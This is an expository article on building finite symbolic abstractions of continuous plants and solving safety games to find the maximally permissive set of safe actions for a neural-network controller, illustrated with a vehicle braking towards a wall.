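# Finite abstractions for finding the safe control actions of a neural-network controller

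## A neural network in a control loop, and the question of which actions are safe

A neural-network controller is a trained network that maps the measured state of a physical system, called the plant, to a control action. In a car, for example, it might use the speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead to choose a braking force. The plant and controller form a closed loop because each action changes the state from which the network computes the next one. Training improves the network's average performance but does not guarantee how it behaves in the worst case. Finite abstraction is one way to address this problem. It replaces the continuous plant with a finite-state model small enough for a computer to work out which actions, in each region of the state space, allow the plant to stay safe forever.

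### The closed loop and its safety specification

The notation here follows Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. The current state is $x$, the action is $u$, and $w$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that the controller does not choose. The state one step later is

$$x' = f(x, u, w), \qquad x \in X,\ u \in U,\ w \in W.$$

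All three sets are closed and bounded. The bound on $W$ matters because a guarantee derived from this model covers every disturbance inside $W$ and none outside it. At each step, the network supplies the action $u = N(x)$.

A real plant moves continuously, while its controller works in steps. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the network computes an action at fixed intervals and the actuators hold it constant until the next update. The function $f$ gives the result of running the plant for one interval. A car can hit something partway through an interval, so Kresse and colleagues also bound all the states that the plant passes through between updates.

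A safety specification defines a set $G$ of safe states, and all other states form the unsafe set. The state must remain in $G$ forever, whatever disturbances from $W$ occur. The specification does not require the system to do anything useful, so a car that stays parked can satisfy it.

### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

The obvious check, which rejects any action whose next state is unsafe, is not enough to enforce such a specification, because a collision can become unavoidable many steps before it happens. Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, and updates its action every tenth of a second. It needs 40 metres to stop, so if the obstacle is 30 metres away, even full braking ends in a crash at 10 metres per second. But the car covers only about two metres in one interval, so the next state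 is collision-free under every action, including hard acceleration, and the check allows them all. It begins to reject actions only when the gap has shrunk to about two metres.

The mistake happens earlier, at 41 metres, when the car can still stop. If it coasts for a single control interval, it reaches 39 metres at the same speed, and no later action can prevent a collision, even though full braking from then on would delay the impact by more than three seconds, or thirty control steps. To stay safe, the car has to brake during that interval at roughly 2.5 metres per second squared or harder. Kresse and colleagues study a version of this problem with a moving vehicle ahead, where a curve in the plane of gap and closing speed separates the states in which braking can still prevent a collision from those in which it can't.

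Looking further ahead helps, but a fixed horizon has the same flaw. Girard's lecture *Symbolic Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2023) gives the example of a wheeled robot that cannot stop because it has a minimum forward speed. It must stay inside a region with sharp corners. Girard set it to track a point in one of the corners under model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions and carries out the first. Although each plan covered 20 steps, the controller stopped at step 13 because no sequence of actions satisfied the constraints any more.

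### The allowable-action set

At 41 metres, the car needs a list of the actions after which it can still be kept safe forever. This list is the state's allowable-action set, and its exact definition uses the notion of controlled invariance from control theory. A set $C$ of safe states is controlled invariant if for every $x$ in $C$ there is an action $u$ such that, for every disturbance $w$, the next state $f(x,u,w)$ is also in $C$. The action comes before the disturbance in this definition because the controller must choose $u$ before it can observe $w$.

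If two sets have this property, so does their union, since a state in either one can use the action that keeps it there. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) draws the consequence that there is a single largest controlled invariant set, containing all the others. Call it $C^*$. The allowable actions at a safe state $x$ are then

$$A(x) = \{\, u \in U : f(x,u,w) \in C^* \text{ for every } w \in W \,\}.$$

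So $A$ maps each state to a set of actions. If the state starts in $C^*$ and the controller always takes its action from $A(x)$, the state stays in $C^*$, and therefore in $G$. An action outside $A(x)$ lets some disturbance push the state out of $C^*$, and from there no controller can guarantee safety. Control theorists call a set-valued controller like $A$ maximally permissive, because it allows every action that any safe controller could allow.

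Corsi and colleagues point to two properties that make safety requirements unusually convenient. The current state is enough to decide which actions are allowable, so the map needs no record of the past, and the maximally permissive controller is unique. Requirements to reach a goal lack this uniqueness. For example, one controller may steer a robot left around an obstacle and another may steer it right, and both reach the goal, but a robot free to switch between them at every step may never get past the obstacle. Switching between safe controllers is still safe, so a designer can give a learning algorithm the whole map and let it choose any action the map allows.

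### Why the exact answer is out of reach

One way to find $C^*$ is to start with all of $G$, delete every state from which no action guarantees staying in the remaining set, and repeat until no more states can be deleted. In a continuous space, this procedure may never end. According to *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Uncertain Linear Systems against $\omega$-Regular Properties* (2021), it stops after finitely many rounds under extra assumptions on the dynamics or the shapes of the sets, but not in general.

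Even checking whether a proposed set is controlled invariant can be hard. Villanueva and Houska (2026), in *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete*, consider about the simplest case, a linear plant without disturbances and a candidate set that is a polytope (a bounded region with flat faces). If the polytope is given as a list of its corners, the check is quick, because it only requires finding an action at each corner that keeps the state inside, and blends of those actions work at every other point. If it is given as a list of inequalities, one for each face, the problem is coNP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The list of corners can be much longer than the list of inequalities. For example, a cube in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ faces but $2^n$ corners. Computing the largest controlled invariant set exactly is at least as hard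 as checking a candidate.

For nonlinear plants, no algorithm can always compute $C^*$ exactly in a form that allows comparison with a given region. *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) starts from a known result about maps built from finitely many affine pieces (an affine function is a linear one plus a constant). In two or more dimensions, no algorithm can decide for every such map whether some trajectory from one region ever enters another. Such a map amounts to a plant with only one action, so an algorithm that always returned $C^*$ in that form would decide this. Kresse and colleagues cite a similar result from 1995 for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches such as gear changes.

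A neural network can make reachability undecidable even when the plant is trivial. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) show this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* with a plant that only returns the action as the next state. The state consists of a line number in a program and the values of two counters. The network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and each pass through it executes one instruction of the program. The loop reaches a chosen target exactly when the program halts, which no algorithm can decide for all programs. The counters can grow without limit, unlike the state of a car, and nobody trains a network to behave like this. The theorem rules out a method that always gives a correct answer, but it gives little indication of how hard a typical cruise controller is to check.

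Bazille and colleagues also found a decidable variant. If every state is rounded to a grid of fixed precision, only finitely many states remain and a computer can in principle follow them all, though the problem is still PSPACE-complete and can take very long to solve in the worst case. Rounding alone cannot guarantee safety, because the rounded system may miss an obstacle that the true one hits. A symbolic abstraction is also finite, but it includes every behaviour that the plant can show, along with some that it cannot. The same deletion procedure must then end, and its result is sound. If the model's assumptions hold, it never keeps an unsafe action, though it may reject safe ones. For his robot that cannot stop, Girard computed a set of safe starting states in about two minutes, from a model with 109,200 regions and 40 actions.

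### What a ReLU network computes

Many of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. A layer takes a vector $z$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies the ReLU to each entry:

$$z \mapsto \max\{Wz + b,\ 0\}.$$

(This $W$ is the weight matrix, not the disturbance set.) The network consists of several such layers in sequence, and the last one often omits the maximum so that outputs can be negative.

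Every function of this kind is continuous and piecewise affine. The state space splits into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and on region $R_i$ the network computes $N(x) = K_i x + b_i$ for some matrix $K_i$ and vector $b_i$. Once we fix which units are on (positive) and which are off (zero), each layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network is affine. The formula changes where a unit switches, but that unit's output is zero on both sides of the switch, so the function has a kink and no jump. For example, the network $\max\{x,0\} - \max\{x-1,0\}$, with one input and two units, has three pieces. It equals 0 for $x < 0$, $x$ for $0 \le x \le 1$, and 1 for $x > 1$.

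This is useful for control because an affine feedback law, given by a gain matrix $K_i$ and an offset vector $b_i$, is much simpler than a deep network. In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) use this to ask which gains and offsets are safe in each part of the state space, a question they can answer before any network exists. But the description does not make a given network easy to analyse. A network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, although many may match no input. Schilling and Zimmermann recall that even for a single pass through a ReLU network, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in one polyhedral region produces an output in another.

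### A model of the plant or a model of the loop

Some finite models describe the closed loop with one particular neural network as the controller. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds such a model for linear plants with Gaussian noise. It represents the loop as a graph and computes upper bounds on the probability of moving from one node to another. It uses these bounds to find the initial states from which the system avoids unsafe configurations over a set time with a chosen confidence. The bounds apply only to that network, so retraining the network means computing them again.

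A model of the plant under all possible actions does not include the neural network. Its transitions record where each action could lead from each region, and the sets of allowable actions follow from them. Corsi and colleagues can therefore treat the learned controller as a black box, of any size and from any supplier. Sun and Shoukry's model covers a whole family of networks. Its transitions are labeled with sets of affine feedback laws instead of single actions, and it captures every piecewise-affine controller whose gains and offsets lie within given bounds.

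Each kind of model provides information that the other doesn't. A network may compute a fatal action in some state and still be safe, if the loop never reaches that state from where it starts. A model of the loop can establish this, whereas a comparison with the allowable-action sets would flag the action. When a model of the loop shows a possible collision, the allowable-action sets show what the network should have done instead, which the loop model alone does not.

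### Where the allowable actions come in, and where the idea came from

Sun and Shoukry sort earlier work on safe learned controllers by the stage at which it addresses safety, and a set of allowable actions is useful at each stage. During training, the set can restrict the network to safe controllers. Sun and Shoukry object that common alternatives, such as penalising unsafe behaviour in the reward, provide no proof that the trained network is safe. At run time, a component called a shield can compare each proposed action with the set and replace it if it is not allowable. An engineer can also check a finished network's actions against the set, region by region, and repair them where they fall outside it.

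The idea of computing everything a safe controller may do is older than its application to neural networks. Villanueva and Houska trace control invariance to the theory of invariant subspaces for linear systems, which dates from 1969. The idea of permitting every safe action comes from the study of discrete-event systems, such as production lines, whose behaviour is a sequence of separate events. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham set out its theory in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). Their supervisor observes the events and can forbid some of them, such as the start of a machine. It cannot prevent others, such as a breakdown, and it can never force an event to happen. A designer specifies which sequences of events are legal. Ramadge and Wonham reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest subset of these sequences that a supervisor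 can enforce. Breakdowns correspond to the disturbances in the car example, and the largest enforceable subset corresponds to the maximally permissive controller.

Their plants were already discrete. Symbolic control, the subject of Girard's lecture, extends the approach to continuous plants with nonlinear dynamics and bounded disturbances. The designer builds a finite model of the plant, computes a controller for that model, and translates it into a controller for the original plant.

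## Turning a continuous system into a finite model

A symbolic abstraction consists of a finite set of cells, a finite set of action labels and, for each cell and label, a list of the cells where the plant could be one step later. To build one, a designer partitions the state space into cells and picks the labels. For each cell and label, the designer computes a set that contains every state the plant could reach in one step, and adds a transition to every cell that intersects this set. In *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) worked out when a controller for such a model also works on the plant. Corsi and colleagues build their shields for learned controllers on that result.

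### A vehicle approaching a wall

A small example shows each step. A vehicle drives towards a wall that is $d$ metres away, with $0 \le d < 12$. Its speed $v$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres per step. At each step the controller can brake (lower the speed by 1), hold the speed, or accelerate (raise it by 1), provided that the new speed stays between 0 and 3. So the vehicle can't brake at speed 0 or accelerate at speed 3. If $v'$ is the new speed, the next distance is

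$$d' = d - v' - s, \qquad 0 \le s \le 0.5,$$

where $s$ is a slip that the controller does not choose, as on a wet floor. At new speed 0 there is no slip. A distance below 0 is a collision.

The speed already takes only four values, so only the distance needs partitioning. We divide it into twelve one-metre cells, numbered from 0, so that cell $k$ contains the distances $k \le d < k+1$. Combined with the four speeds, this gives 48 cells. One more cell represents every collision. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (Meyer, Girard and Witrant, 2017) adds a cell of this kind, called "Out", for everything beyond the safe set.

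Now take cell 3 at speed 2. The vehicle is at least 3 and less than 4 metres from the wall. If it holds its speed, it moves 2 metres and slips by up to half a metre, so the next distance is at least 0.5 and less than 2. The three actions give:

| Action | New speed | Next distance | Next cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | $1.5 \le d' < 3$ | 1 and 2 |
| Hold | 2 | $0.5 \le d' < 2$ | 0 and 1 |
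| Accelerate | 3 | $-0.5 \le d' < 1$ | collision and 0 |

Repeating the calculation for all 120 pairs of a cell and an available action gives 201 transitions, which make up the entire model. The model no longer contains $d$ or $s$. Where a pair has two possible next cells, the model records that either can happen, but not whether the slip or the starting point inside the cell determines which one.

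### The general construction

For a plant $x' = f(x,u,w)$, let $X_q$ be the set of states in cell $q$, and let $Y_{q,u}$ be a set that contains every state the plant can reach in one step from $X_q$ under action $u$, whatever the disturbance. Girard writes the transitions of the finite model as

$$\hat F(q,u) = \{\, q' : X_{q'} \cap Y_{q,u} \neq \emptyset \,\}, \qquad \text{where } f(X_q, u, W) \subseteq Y_{q,u}.$$

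The set $Y_{q,u}$ is an over-approximation, which means it contains every state the plant can reach and possibly some it cannot. Designers usually use boxes for both the cells and the sets $Y_{q,u}$, because a program can check whether two boxes intersect by comparing their endpoints.

Real models are much larger than the wall example. Reissig and colleagues apply the construction to a vehicle in a maze, whose state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. Their cells measure 0.2 by 0.2 units in position and a thirty-fifth of a full turn in heading, for a total of 91,035 cells. With 49 combinations of velocity and steering angle, the model has 37,266,181 transitions, an average of more than eight per cell and action. A laptop-class processor computed them in 2.25 seconds. Headings that differ by a full turn count as the same, so the model stays finite however often the vehicle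 circles.

Even when every reachable set is exact, the model contains behaviour that the plant does not have. If the vehicle starts in cell 3 at speed 1 and holds that speed for two steps, it is at least 1.5 metres from the wall after the first step and at least 0 metres away after the second, so it cannot have collided. In the model, the first step can lead to cell 1, which also contains the distance 1.0. From that distance, another metre of travel and a slip of 0.5 metres end in a collision. The model includes this impossible crash because a transition does not preserve the vehicle's position within its cell. This kind of error makes a controller too cautious but never unsafe. Smaller cells reduce the error but require more computing time and memory.

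The transitions also depend on whether neighboring cells share their edges. The wall example uses half-open cells, so each distance belongs to exactly one cell. Reissig and colleagues use closed boxes, so a state on a shared edge belongs to more than one cell. With closed cells, holding speed 2 from cell 3 gives $0.5 \le d' \le 2$. This set touches cell 2 at a single point, so the model needs a third transition.

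In return, closed cells provide a safety margin. Girard proves that if all the cells are closed, the guarantees still hold under an additional, unmodelled disturbance of size up to some $\varepsilon > 0$. This is because a closed, bounded reachable set that does not intersect a closed cell is a positive distance from it. There are finitely many such distances, so the smallest is also positive. With half-open cells the distance can be zero, as it is here between the set $0.5 \le d' < 2$ and cell 2.

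### Bounding the states reachable in one step

The set $Y_{q,u}$ has to cover infinitely many starting states and disturbances, so a finite number of simulations cannot produce it without some knowledge of how $f$ behaves between the simulated points. The available methods require different information about $f$.

If $f$ is monotone, two evaluations are enough to bound the reachable set. In the wall example, the next distance increases with $d$ and decreases with $s$, so its lowest value comes from the smallest distance and the largest slip, $3 - 2 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and its upper limit comes from the largest distance and no slip, $4 - 2 - 0 = 2$. In any dimension, two opposite corners give the tightest box that contains the reachable set.

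Many plants are not monotone, and for them a designer can use bounds on the derivatives. The program evaluates $f$ once, at the centre of the cell and of the disturbance box, and then widens the result. If the cell has half-widths $\delta_x$, the disturbance box has half-widths $\delta_w$, and the matrices $D_x$ and $D_w$ bound the absolute values of the derivatives of $f$, the half-widths of the resulting box are

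$$\delta_y = D_x\, \delta_x + D_w\, \delta_w.$$

For cell 3 at speed 2 under "hold", the centre is $3.5 - 2 - 0.25 = 1.25$ and the half-width is $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. The result is the closed interval from 0.5 to 2, so a program that uses it unchanged adds the transition to cell 2 that the vehicle cannot make. A Lipschitz constant is a cruder version of the same idea. It is a single number that bounds the ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. Using it replaces the box with a ball, so every direction gets the spread of the direction with the largest spread.

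When a differential equation describes the plant, the spread has to be followed through the whole control interval. Reissig and colleagues do this with what they call a growth bound. They consider $\dot x = f(x,u)$ plus a disturbance whose components have absolute value at most $w$, and hold the action constant for a time $\tau$. Suppose two trajectories start at most $r$ apart, component by component, and the disturbance acts on only one of them. At time $t$ they are then at most $\rho(t)$ apart, where

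$$\dot\rho(t) = L(u)\,\rho(t) + w, \qquad \rho(0) = r.$$

The first term describes how the existing gap grows or shrinks, and the second describes how the disturbance adds to it. The growth bound $\beta(r,u)$ is the value of $\rho$ at $t = \tau$, the end of the interval. For each cell, the program sets $r$ to the cell's half-widths, simulates the undisturbed plant once from the cell's centre, and puts a box with half-widths $\beta(r,u)$ around the endpoint.

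The entries of the matrix $L(u)$ bound the derivatives of $f$, in absolute value off the diagonal and with their signs on the diagonal. Keeping the signs can make the estimate much tighter. For example, the trajectories of the plant $\dot x = -x + u$ approach each other, and with $L = -1$ and $\tau = 1$, a half-width of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.18. A standard Lipschitz estimate uses only the derivative's absolute value, 1, and gives a half-width of about 1.36. The bounds in $L$ must also hold at every state the plant may visit during the interval, including those outside the starting cell, so the program must first compute a rough enclosure of the trajectories.

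Because $L$ depends on the action, gentler actions have smaller reachable sets. For the vehicle in the maze, standing still adds no spread. At the highest velocity and sharpest steering angle in the model, a position half-width of 0.1 grows to about 0.129, entirely because the vehicle's heading inside the cell is uncertain.

Interval arithmetic can bound the derivatives, and it can also enclose the reachable set directly. It replaces every number with an interval and every operation with one on intervals, so the result always contains the true answer. The result can be too wide, however, because repeated occurrences of a variable are treated as unrelated. For $x(1-x)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic multiplies two intervals from 0 to 1 and returns the interval from 0 to 1, although the expression never exceeds 0.25. Splitting the input into two halves lowers the upper limit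 to 0.5. Reissig and colleagues recommend the same method for reachable sets. Covering a cell with smaller boxes, bounding the successors of each and taking the union makes the transitions more accurate without adding cells to the model.

### Why simulated transitions are not enough

A simpler way to find transitions is to pick some states in a cell, simulate the plant for one step from each, and record which cell it ends up in. If the simulator is accurate, every transition found this way is real. But sampling can miss some transitions, which is dangerous because a controller for the finite model treats an action as safe when no listed transition leads to an unsafe cell.

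Suppose the vehicle is in cell 1 at speed 2 and brakes. Its new speed is 1 and its next distance is at least $-0.5$ and less than 1. So it either hits the wall or ends up in cell 0 at speed 1, where it can brake again and stop. It hits the wall if the slip is greater than its starting distance minus one metre. If a simulation draws the starting distance and the slip uniformly at random, the probability of a crash is 0.25 in each run. The probability that none of ten runs ends in a crash is $0.75^{10}$, about 5.6 percent. If that happens, braking is then marked as safe in the model, even though the vehicle can crash from that cell.

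The same calculation applies to each of the 81 pairs of cell and action that have two possible next cells. With ten runs per pair, the model would miss four or five transitions on average. A hundred runs per pair would almost certainly find them all, but this plant is unusually easy. If a plant has six state variables and a transition occurs only when each of them lies in the lowest tenth of its range within the cell, on average one uniform sample in a million will find that transition.

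Taking more samples makes a missed transition less likely but does not rule it out. A strict guarantee requires a bound on how quickly $f$ varies. With that bound, each sample accounts for a neighbourhood around it, and the model is an over-approximation once these neighbourhoods cover the cell and the disturbance set. Methods that learn the model from data either assume such a bound or provide only a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

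### Action values and action boxes

Each label in the wall example is a single action value. Corsi and colleagues set up their model the same way, using finitely many values from the action space, usually evenly spaced. But a neural network usually outputs a real number. If the labels are speed changes of $-1$, 0 and 1, and the network outputs $-0.4$, the model has no transitions for that action and so provides no information about it.

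A control value between two safe values is not necessarily safe. For example, a vehicle may be able to avoid a pole by steering left or right, but hit it if it takes the average of the two steering angles.

One solution is to round the network's output to one of the labels before it reaches the plant, so that the model covers the action the plant receives. The guarantee then depends on the rounding step and no longer holds if an engineer later removes it to make the motion smoother. Rounding also changes outputs that were already harmless.

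The alternative is to use boxes of actions as labels. For each cell and box, the program over-approximates the set of states that the plant can reach under any action in the box. If the boxes cover the action space, every output of the network lies in at least one of them. Meyer and colleagues also use reachable sets for whole sets of actions, but for a different purpose. They split a large plant into subsystems, and the model of each subsystem fixes some components of the action and lets the others take any value in their range.

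Action boxes preserve the guarantee because the network's output within a box can be treated like an actuator error. To account for such errors, Reissig and colleagues let a command $u$ reach the plant as any value in a set $P(u)$, and build the finite model so that its transitions under $u$ include the results of all these values. If $P(u)$ is an action box, the guarantee covers any network output within the box, even though that output varies with the exact state inside a cell.

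A box of actions has more possible outcomes than a single value, which makes the model more cautious. Suppose the vehicle could change its speed by any amount between $-1$ and 1, so that the model also needed speed intervals. From cell 3 at exactly speed 2, the value 0 leads to cells 0 and 1. The box from $-0.5$ to 0 leads to new speeds between 1.5 and 2 and next distances from 0.5 up to 2.5, so it can also end in cell 2. A box is allowable only if all its actions are, so one dangerous action also rules out the safe actions in its box. Narrower boxes exclude fewer safe actions, but the program has to compute transitions for more boxes.

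A label can also be a set of affine feedback laws, as in Sun and Shoukry's work, which lets the action vary continuously with the state within a cell.

### Safety between the sampling instants

The transitions describe the plant only at the moments when the controller updates its action. This is enough in the wall example because the vehicle never moves away from the wall, so it is closest at the end of each step. If the obstacle were a thin barrier with free space behind it, a vehicle at speed 3 could be in front of the barrier at one sampling instant and behind it at the next. A finite model that checked only the sampled positions would miss the collision.

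In the maze problem of Reissig and colleagues, the specification constrains the vehicle only at sampling times. The vehicle can travel about 0.32 units in one control interval, which is more than the width of a cell, so it could clip the corner of an obstacle between samples and still meet the specification.

They also describe how to remedy this by strengthening the specification until safety at the sampling instants implies safety in between. If the plant's speed is at most $V$ and the interval lasts $\tau$, every point on its path lies within $V\tau/2$ of its position at the start or end of the interval. A designer can therefore enlarge each obstacle by $V\tau/2$ on all sides and require the sampled positions to stay outside the enlarged obstacles. For the vehicle in the maze, this margin would be about 0.16 units.

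A more precise method, used by Kresse and colleagues, bounds all the states the plant passes through during the interval and adds a transition to the collision cell whenever this larger set intersects an obstacle. It takes more computation but excludes less free space, because the bound depends on the plant's direction of motion.

Shortening the control interval also reduces the problem, but it can make the finite model less accurate, because the model rounds the possible states outwards to whole cells at every step, and shorter intervals mean more steps. If the vehicle starts in cell 3 and holds speed 1 for one full step, it ends in cell 1 or 2. If the step is split into two halves, each with half the travel and half the slip, the model gives cells 2 and 3 after the first half and cells 1, 2 and 3 after the second. It still includes cell 3, although the vehicle has certainly left that cell.

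### Why a controller for the finite model works on the plant

A controller computed from the finite model chooses actions for cells, whereas the plant moves through a continuum of states. What connects the two is a feedback refinement relation, the main concept that Reissig and colleagues introduce. Let $Q(x)$ be the set of cells that contain the state $x$, which is a single cell if the cells do not overlap. Let $F(x,u)$ be the set of states that the plant can reach from $x$ in one step under $u$, over all disturbances. The relation holds if every state belongs to at least one cell and two conditions are true for every state $x$ and every cell $q$ in $Q(x)$:

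1. Every action that the model offers in $q$ is available to the plant at $x$.
2. For each such action $u$, $Q(F(x,u)) \subseteq \hat F(q,u)$. In words, the model lists every cell that the plant can move to.

Suppose a controller keeps the finite model out of all unsafe cells and is then connected to the plant. At each step, the plant receives an action that the controller allows in the cell containing the current state. The first condition guarantees that the plant can carry out this action. The second guarantees that, whatever the disturbance, the plant's next state lies in a cell that the model includes as a possible successor. The controller allows an action in that cell too, so the same argument applies at every later step. The cells that the plant visits therefore form a path that the controlled model could also have taken, and no such path contains an unsafe cell.

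A cell must count as unsafe if any part of it overlaps the unsafe set. Otherwise the path in the finite model could stay in cells marked safe while the plant was inside an obstacle.

Over-approximation satisfies the second condition. If the plant moves from a state in $X_q$ to $x'$ under $u$, then $x'$ lies in $Y_{q,u}$. Any cell that contains $x'$ therefore meets $Y_{q,u}$, and the model lists it. For example, a vehicle that starts 3.2 metres from the wall, holds its speed of 2 and slips by 0.4 metres ends up 0.8 metres from the wall. This position is in cell 0, which is on the list for cell 3.

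The first condition would fail in the wall example if the model allowed "brake" at speed 0. It can also fail when a differential equation has no solution for the whole control interval. A state that follows $\dot x = x^2$ from $x = 2$ grows without bound within half a second, so with a one-second interval there is no next state. If this happens for even one state in a cell, the model must exclude the action for the entire cell. Reissig and colleagues point out that interval methods reveal such cases, because the computed reachable set becomes unbounded.

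The two conditions are also necessary. Reissig and colleagues prove that the relation must hold if every controller that meets a specification on the finite model also meets it on the plant when given only cell-level information about the plant's state. So a designer who leaves out a possible transition cannot rely on the model for all specifications, although a particular controller may still work.

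The resulting controller is simple to run because it needs only the current cell and a table of actions. It uses the same set of allowable actions throughout a cell. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) describes this as a limitation because it restricts the designer to piecewise constant controllers. A neural network is less restricted. When a cell has several allowable actions, the network can choose different ones at different points in the cell, and the argument above covers each choice.

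### Alternating simulation and bisimulation

An older condition, alternating simulation, lets the plant's action differ from the label in the model and depend on the exact state. In cell 3 at speed 2, a single label could mean "brake if the distance is below 3.5 metres, otherwise hold". Braking then leads to cells 1 and 2 at speed 1, and holding leads to cell 1 at speed 2, so the label avoids cell 0, whereas "hold" alone does not. But the controller must know the exact distance to apply this label. Where cells overlap, alternating simulation also requires the model to list only one of the cells that contain the next state. The controller may then have to run the finite model alongside the plant to keep track of which cell to use, and Reissig and colleagues note that such a model can have millions of states and billions of transitions. Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues (2024) show in *Memoryless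 concretization relation* that the controller does not have to run the model when the cells form a partition.

Bisimulation requires a match in both directions, so the plant must also be able to reproduce every transition of the model from every state in the cell. The wall example fails this test because the model allows a move from cell 3 to cell 0 under "hold" at speed 2, but a vehicle that starts 3.9 metres from the wall stays at least 1.4 metres away. A finite model that passed would contain no spurious crashes, and the largest safe set computed from it would be exact for the chosen actions. Since reachability is undecidable for nonlinear plants in general, no algorithm can produce such a model for all of them. A feedback refinement relation requires a match only from the plant to the model, which over-approximation can provide.

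## Computing the allowable actions from the finite model

The finite model lists where each action could lead. To work out which actions leave a way to stay safe forever, Corsi and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two players who take turns. The controller picks an action in the current cell, and the environment then picks any of the cells that the model lists for that action. The controller loses if the play enters an unsafe cell or a cell with no available action, and wins otherwise.

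The environment stands for everything the controller does not decide. In the wall example, this includes the slip and the vehicle's exact position within its cell. The environment is modeled as an opponent trying to cause a collision, so a controller that wins the game is safe on any floor that satisfies the model's assumptions. The game has no probabilities, so an unlikely transition counts as much as a likely one.

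### Deleting the cells that cannot stay safe

Let $\hat G$ be the set of cells that contain no unsafe state, and let $\hat U(q)$ be the set of actions available in cell $q$. For any set $R$ of cells, define

$$\mathrm{Pre}(R) = \{\, q : \text{some } u \in \hat U(q) \text{ has } \hat F(q,u) \subseteq R \,\}.$$

These are the cells from which the controller can make sure that the next cell lies in $R$. In Girard's form, the algorithm is

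$$R_0 = \hat G, \qquad R_{k+1} = \hat G \cap \mathrm{Pre}(R_k).$$

This is the deletion procedure from the first section, applied to cells instead of states. Each pass deletes every cell in which all the actions may lead to an unsafe or already deleted cell, and the algorithm stops when a pass deletes nothing. The cells in the final set $R^*$ are the winning cells, and all others are losing. In a winning cell $q$, an action is allowable if all its successors have survived:

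$$\hat A(q) = \{\, u \in \hat U(q) : \hat F(q,u) \subseteq R^* \,\}.$$

The restriction to available actions is easy to overlook, but a program without it would treat unavailable actions as safe. An unavailable action, such as "brake" at speed 0, has no transitions, so its set of successors is empty and therefore a subset of every $R$.

The algorithm terminates. Enlarging $R$ can only enlarge $\mathrm{Pre}(R)$, so $R_1 \subseteq R_0$ implies $R_2 \subseteq R_1$, and so on. A deleted cell therefore never returns. Every pass except the last deletes at least one of the finitely many safe cells, so the number of passes is at most the number of safe cells plus one.

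Each intermediate set $R_k$ contains the cells from which the controller can avoid unsafe cells for $k$ steps. A designer can't stop the computation early and use the remaining cells, because some of them may be safe for only $k$ steps. Girard's model predictive controller had the same weakness when it planned 20 steps ahead and got stuck in a corner.

### Solving the vehicle example

In the wall example, the algorithm starts with the 48 collision-free cells. A new speed $v'$ of at least 1 moves the vehicle from cell $k$ to cell $k - v'$ or $k - v' - 1$, and a negative cell number means a collision. A new speed of 0 leaves the vehicle where it is.

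The first pass deletes the five cells in which even braking may cause a collision: cells 0 and 1 at speed 2, and cells 0, 1 and 2 at speed 3. It deletes none of the cells at speed 1, because the vehicle can stop at once.

The second pass deletes cells 3 and 4 at speed 3. From cell 4, for example, braking leads to cell 1 or 2 at speed 2, and the first pass already deleted cell 1 at that speed. Holding speed 3 is also unsafe, because it leads to cell 0 or 1 at speed 3.

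The third pass deletes nothing. Braking from cell 5 at speed 3 leads to cell 2 or 3 at speed 2, and neither has been deleted. So 7 of the 48 cells are losing and 41 are winning.

The allowable actions then depend only on the distance and the new speed. If the vehicle can reach the new speed in one step, a new speed of 0 is allowable in every cell, 1 in cells 2 and up, 2 in cells 5 and up, and 3 in cells 9 and up.

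In cell 3 at speed 2, "accelerate" may hit the wall immediately. "Hold" causes no collision on the next step, but it leads to cell 0 or 1 at speed 2, and both are losing. This is the same kind of mistake as coasting in the car 41 metres from an obstacle. Only "brake" is allowable, since it leads to cell 1 or 2 at speed 1, from which the vehicle can stop.

The algorithm rules out 39 of the 120 pairs of a cell and an available action. Checking only the next step would rule out 23 of these, because they can cause an immediate collision. It would allow the other 16, although each can lead to a cell where no later action guarantees safety.

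### Why the result is sound and maximally permissive

Soundness follows from the stopping condition. When a pass deletes nothing, $R^* = \hat G \cap \mathrm{Pre}(R^*)$, so every winning cell is safe and has at least one action whose successors all lie in $R^*$. If a controller starts in a winning cell and takes only allowable actions, the next cell is also winning, whichever successor occurs. The same holds at every later step, so the controller never enters an unsafe cell and always has an allowable action.

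No safe controller can allow more. Suppose a controller allows an action outside $\hat A(q)$ in some cell $q$ that the play can reach. The environment can then pick a successor outside $R^*$. If that successor is unsafe, the controller has lost. Otherwise the algorithm deleted it on some pass $k$ because each action available there has a successor that is unsafe or was deleted on an earlier pass. By always picking such a successor, the environment lowers the pass number at every step, so the controller loses within $k$ steps.

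By this argument, even a controller that remembers the entire past cannot safely allow an action outside $\hat A$, so a table that depends only on the current cell can be just as permissive.

The pass numbers also show that the environment has a winning strategy from every losing cell, so either the controller or the environment can win from each cell. *Games on Graphs* (2024) proves this property, known as determinacy, for finite reachability and safety games. The proof ranks each position by the stage at which it joins the set of positions from which one player can force a visit to the target. Here the environment is that player, the unsafe cells are the target, and the pass number is the rank.

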